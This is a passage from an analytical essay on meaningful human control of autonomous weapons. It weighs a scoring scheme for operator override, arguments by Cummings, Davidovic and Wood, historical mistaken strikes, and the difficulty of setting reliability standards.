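Here p is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. Nayak and colleagues set R at 15, which gives a pass mark of 0.875 when p is 0.85 and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. The weapon that leaves no time to intervene would therefore meet only the lower mark.

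The paper gives its own example of the problem, in which override scores 0.60, every other feature scores 1, and the total is 0.88. It therefore requires a system to pass on each feature as well as in total. When p is 0.85, override has to reach about 0.93 and each of the other features 0.85. The table compares this check with using the total alone and with a rule that takes the lowest rating.

| System | Total | Lowest rating | Passes each feature when p is 0.85? |
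|---|---|---|---|
| No time to intervene, otherwise perfect | 0.90 | 0 | No |
| Weak override, otherwise perfect | 0.88 | 0.60 | No |
| No logs, otherwise perfect | 0.90 | 0 | No |
| The paper's hypothetical defensive system | 0.91 | 0.85 | Yes |

The separate check solves the problem only if people apply it, and the treaty clause that Nayak and colleagues propose mentions the total but not the check. The clause would excuse a state from responsibility if its system's total had exceeded the pass mark and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. A state could meet the condition on the total with a weapon that nobody had time to stop.

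Taking the lowest rating would prevent this, but the rule can be too strict. Logs only help investigators after a strike, yet a weapon without them would get 0 even if its users controlled every strike. The captain who switches her gun to automatic over an empty sea would also get 0, although she controls what it can hit. A high rating for time is essential if people rely on a veto, but not if they rely on limits set in advance.

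The numbers are also less exact than they look. Nayak and colleagues describe their weights as illustrative, and no court has adopted a ratio of 15. When the researchers had three copies of a language model rate the same systems independently, all three gave the hypothetical defensive system between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark. None of the five ratings assesses the human operator, either. A system gets full marks for override if a designated operator can always abort, even if that operator is not paying attention.

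### The argument that control is the wrong aim

Some writers would rather measure how well a weapon behaves than how well a person controls it. Their argument has three premises:

1. People sometimes make worse decisions than machines.
2. Nominal control distracts armed forces from better safeguards.
3. What matters in an attack is that the conduct is lawful and reliable, however the decision came about.

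If all three are true, armed forces should ask for proof of good conduct and add a person only where that improves the results.

#### Whether people do worse than machines

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who once flew fighters for the US Navy, describes two mistaken attacks in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In one, in 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. On the radar aircraft supporting the patrol, one person had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the colleague talking to the F-15 pilots did not know. Investigators counted 130 human errors.

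In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the mistake.

Cummings draws different lessons from the two cases. The F-15 pilots had to identify moving aircraft under pressure, which people do badly. But in 2019 she thought machines would do worse, because image-recognition software failed on familiar objects in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side. The warehouse was a fixed target that staff had chosen in advance. For such targets she prefers a Tomahawk missile to a pilot, who may be tired or under fire and can do little to check the target.

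Neither case shows a machine making a better decision than a person. The bombs in Belgrade hit the coordinates people had supplied, so a more reliable weapon would also have hit the embassy. In Iraq, one person knew who was in the helicopters and another could have warned the pilots. Better communication between them might have saved 26 lives without any change to the weapons.

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues more modestly that whether a system works better with a person in the loop is a question of fact, and that the answer may differ between systems. A person may only slow down a ship's defence against a missile. But the hotline workers corrected many of their software's errors, and the F-15E crew over Kosovo steered their weapon away from a church. The premise is true of some tasks, and an army would have to test each one.

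#### Whether nominal control gets in the way

Davidovic warns that armies may end up with "pretend human control" and describes how testing could produce it. Suppose software identifies targets better than people do, but operators keep rejecting its correct answers when something nearby looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail from the display, and the operators start to agree with the software. The test results improve, but the operators now have less information on which to base any disagreement.

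This danger depends on what the testers reward. Developers will remove whatever makes operators hesitate if the tests count only agreement with correct proposals. But if operators must also reject wrong proposals, removing the bus-like object could lower the score, because sometimes the object will be a bus.

People who want real control also worry about false comfort. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for meaningful human control, but observes that putting people in or on the loop comforts us with the thought that humans are accountable. An army that takes such comfort might neglect its maps, databases and civilian-protection staff. According to officials, the US military had cut its civilian-protection staff before the Minab strike. This fits the premise that false comfort leads to neglect, but does not prove that confidence in human approval led to the cuts. The premise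 counts only against nominal control. An army could respond by making control effective or by not using the weapon, and Davidovic herself suggests that armies should perhaps not use AI at all in some cases.

#### Whether good conduct is all that matters

Davidovic compares two ways of defending a base. In one, an operator decides to fire at a man approaching through enemy territory in an enemy uniform with a rocket launcher. In the other, an operator tells an automatic system to fire at anyone who fits the same description. She sees no significant moral difference between them if the information is equally good and the system works at least as well.

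The operator and the system may have equally good information at first but not later. If the man surrenders, an operator who is watching him can see it, but the system's description of a target, like the munition's target profile, may not allow for surrender. Davidovic could accept this example, since the system in it works worse without a person. Her argument leaves open whether there is any reason to want a person to decide when the machine's results are just as good.

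### Certification and control in advance

Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. A senior decision-maker would first certify that a target is legitimate and specify the conditions under which forces may attack it. The weapon's design would need separate certification, based on tests showing that the weapon identifies targets and follows the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end the legal protection that American weapon makers have against liability for battlefield accidents.

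Certifying each target is a form of human control. If the person who certifies a warehouse as a target would have rejected it had it been an embassy, and if she receives accurate information, the attack depends on her informed intent. Cummings mainly rejects the idea that a pilot or drone operator should provide control in the last seconds, under stress and without enough information.

Wood (2026) also rejects the need for live supervision, but he keeps control as the aim. He discusses an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations and can't distinguish a tank from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from farmland, launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be working, or set it to fire only when several sensors agree. He calls a weapon used this way "will-extending", because it carries out what people have decided. A "will-offloading" system leads its users to substitute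 its recommendations for their own judgement, and he considers decision-support software the typical example. On his view, an officer who approves every target may have less control than a commander whose weapon operates unsupervised.

That usefully corrects the belief that a person closer to the moment of attack always has more control. But the commander can also leave her judgement to planning software, if she accepts whatever search area and target profile it suggests. Wood assumes that users act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning during a mission.

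He also counts as control some cases that fall short of effective control. In his example, a man who fires blindly into the air is grossly negligent but still controls his gun. The man controls whether the gun fires but not whom the bullets hit, which is the outcome that concerns the people around him.

### What reliability cannot settle

A certificate applies to conditions like those of the tests. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes operational testing as having representative personnel use a system in its planned environment, but war often departs from plans. *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems* (Singh, 2025) reports simulations in which people and AI systems searched for roadside bombs. Just enlarging the map, with the density of bombs unchanged, greatly changed how well some arrangements performed relative to others. A weapon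 that outperformed human crews on a test range might therefore do worse than them over a larger area.

Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* argues that an autonomous system with the data Petrov had in 1983 would have decided to fire. That depends on its rules, because engineers could have programmed it to wait for confirmation from another sensor. But they would have had to foresee that the satellites might be wrong, whereas Petrov doubted the alarm even though no one had predicted its cause. People also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as the Vincennes crew did, which is a reason to combine people with well-tested machines rather than rely on either alone. Cummings acknowledges, however, that engineers do not yet know how to test such systems for possible errors.

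Better accuracy does not answer the objection about dignity either. Even if a machine convicted fewer innocent people than judges do, a defendant could still object that nobody had considered his case. Someone who shares Sparrow's view of killing would raise the same objection about a soldier whom a machine selects. Article 36 notes that the word "meaningful" brings in such concerns, whereas "sufficient" suggests only a minimum. But the soldier gets no more respect from the careless officer who clicks than he would from a certified machine. Commanders who bomb a barracks at long range don't consider each soldier either, so anyone who raises the objection has to explain which ordinary attacks it would also forbid.

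Responsibility is also separate from accuracy, because even a very reliable weapon will sometimes kill the wrong person, and somebody may have to answer for it. Certification could help by identifying who vouched for the target and who for the design, but it would not make those people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor change.

Someone also has to decide what "better than people" means. In a hypothetical test, human crews and an autonomous weapon search the same area, which contains 100 launchers and many farm lorries.

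| | Launchers destroyed | Lorries destroyed | Lorries as a share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 70 | 4 | 5.4% |
| Autonomous weapon | 95 | 5 | 5.0% |

A smaller share of the weapon's strikes go wrong than of the crews', but it destroys more lorries, so which is better depends on the standard used. A town under rocket fire might prefer the weapon, while the farmers in the valley might prefer the crews. More trials would make the figures more precise but would not show which standard to use. Cummings leaves the standards to future international agreement, and the people who write them will be deciding how many more lorries an army may destroy by mistake to destroy more launchers.
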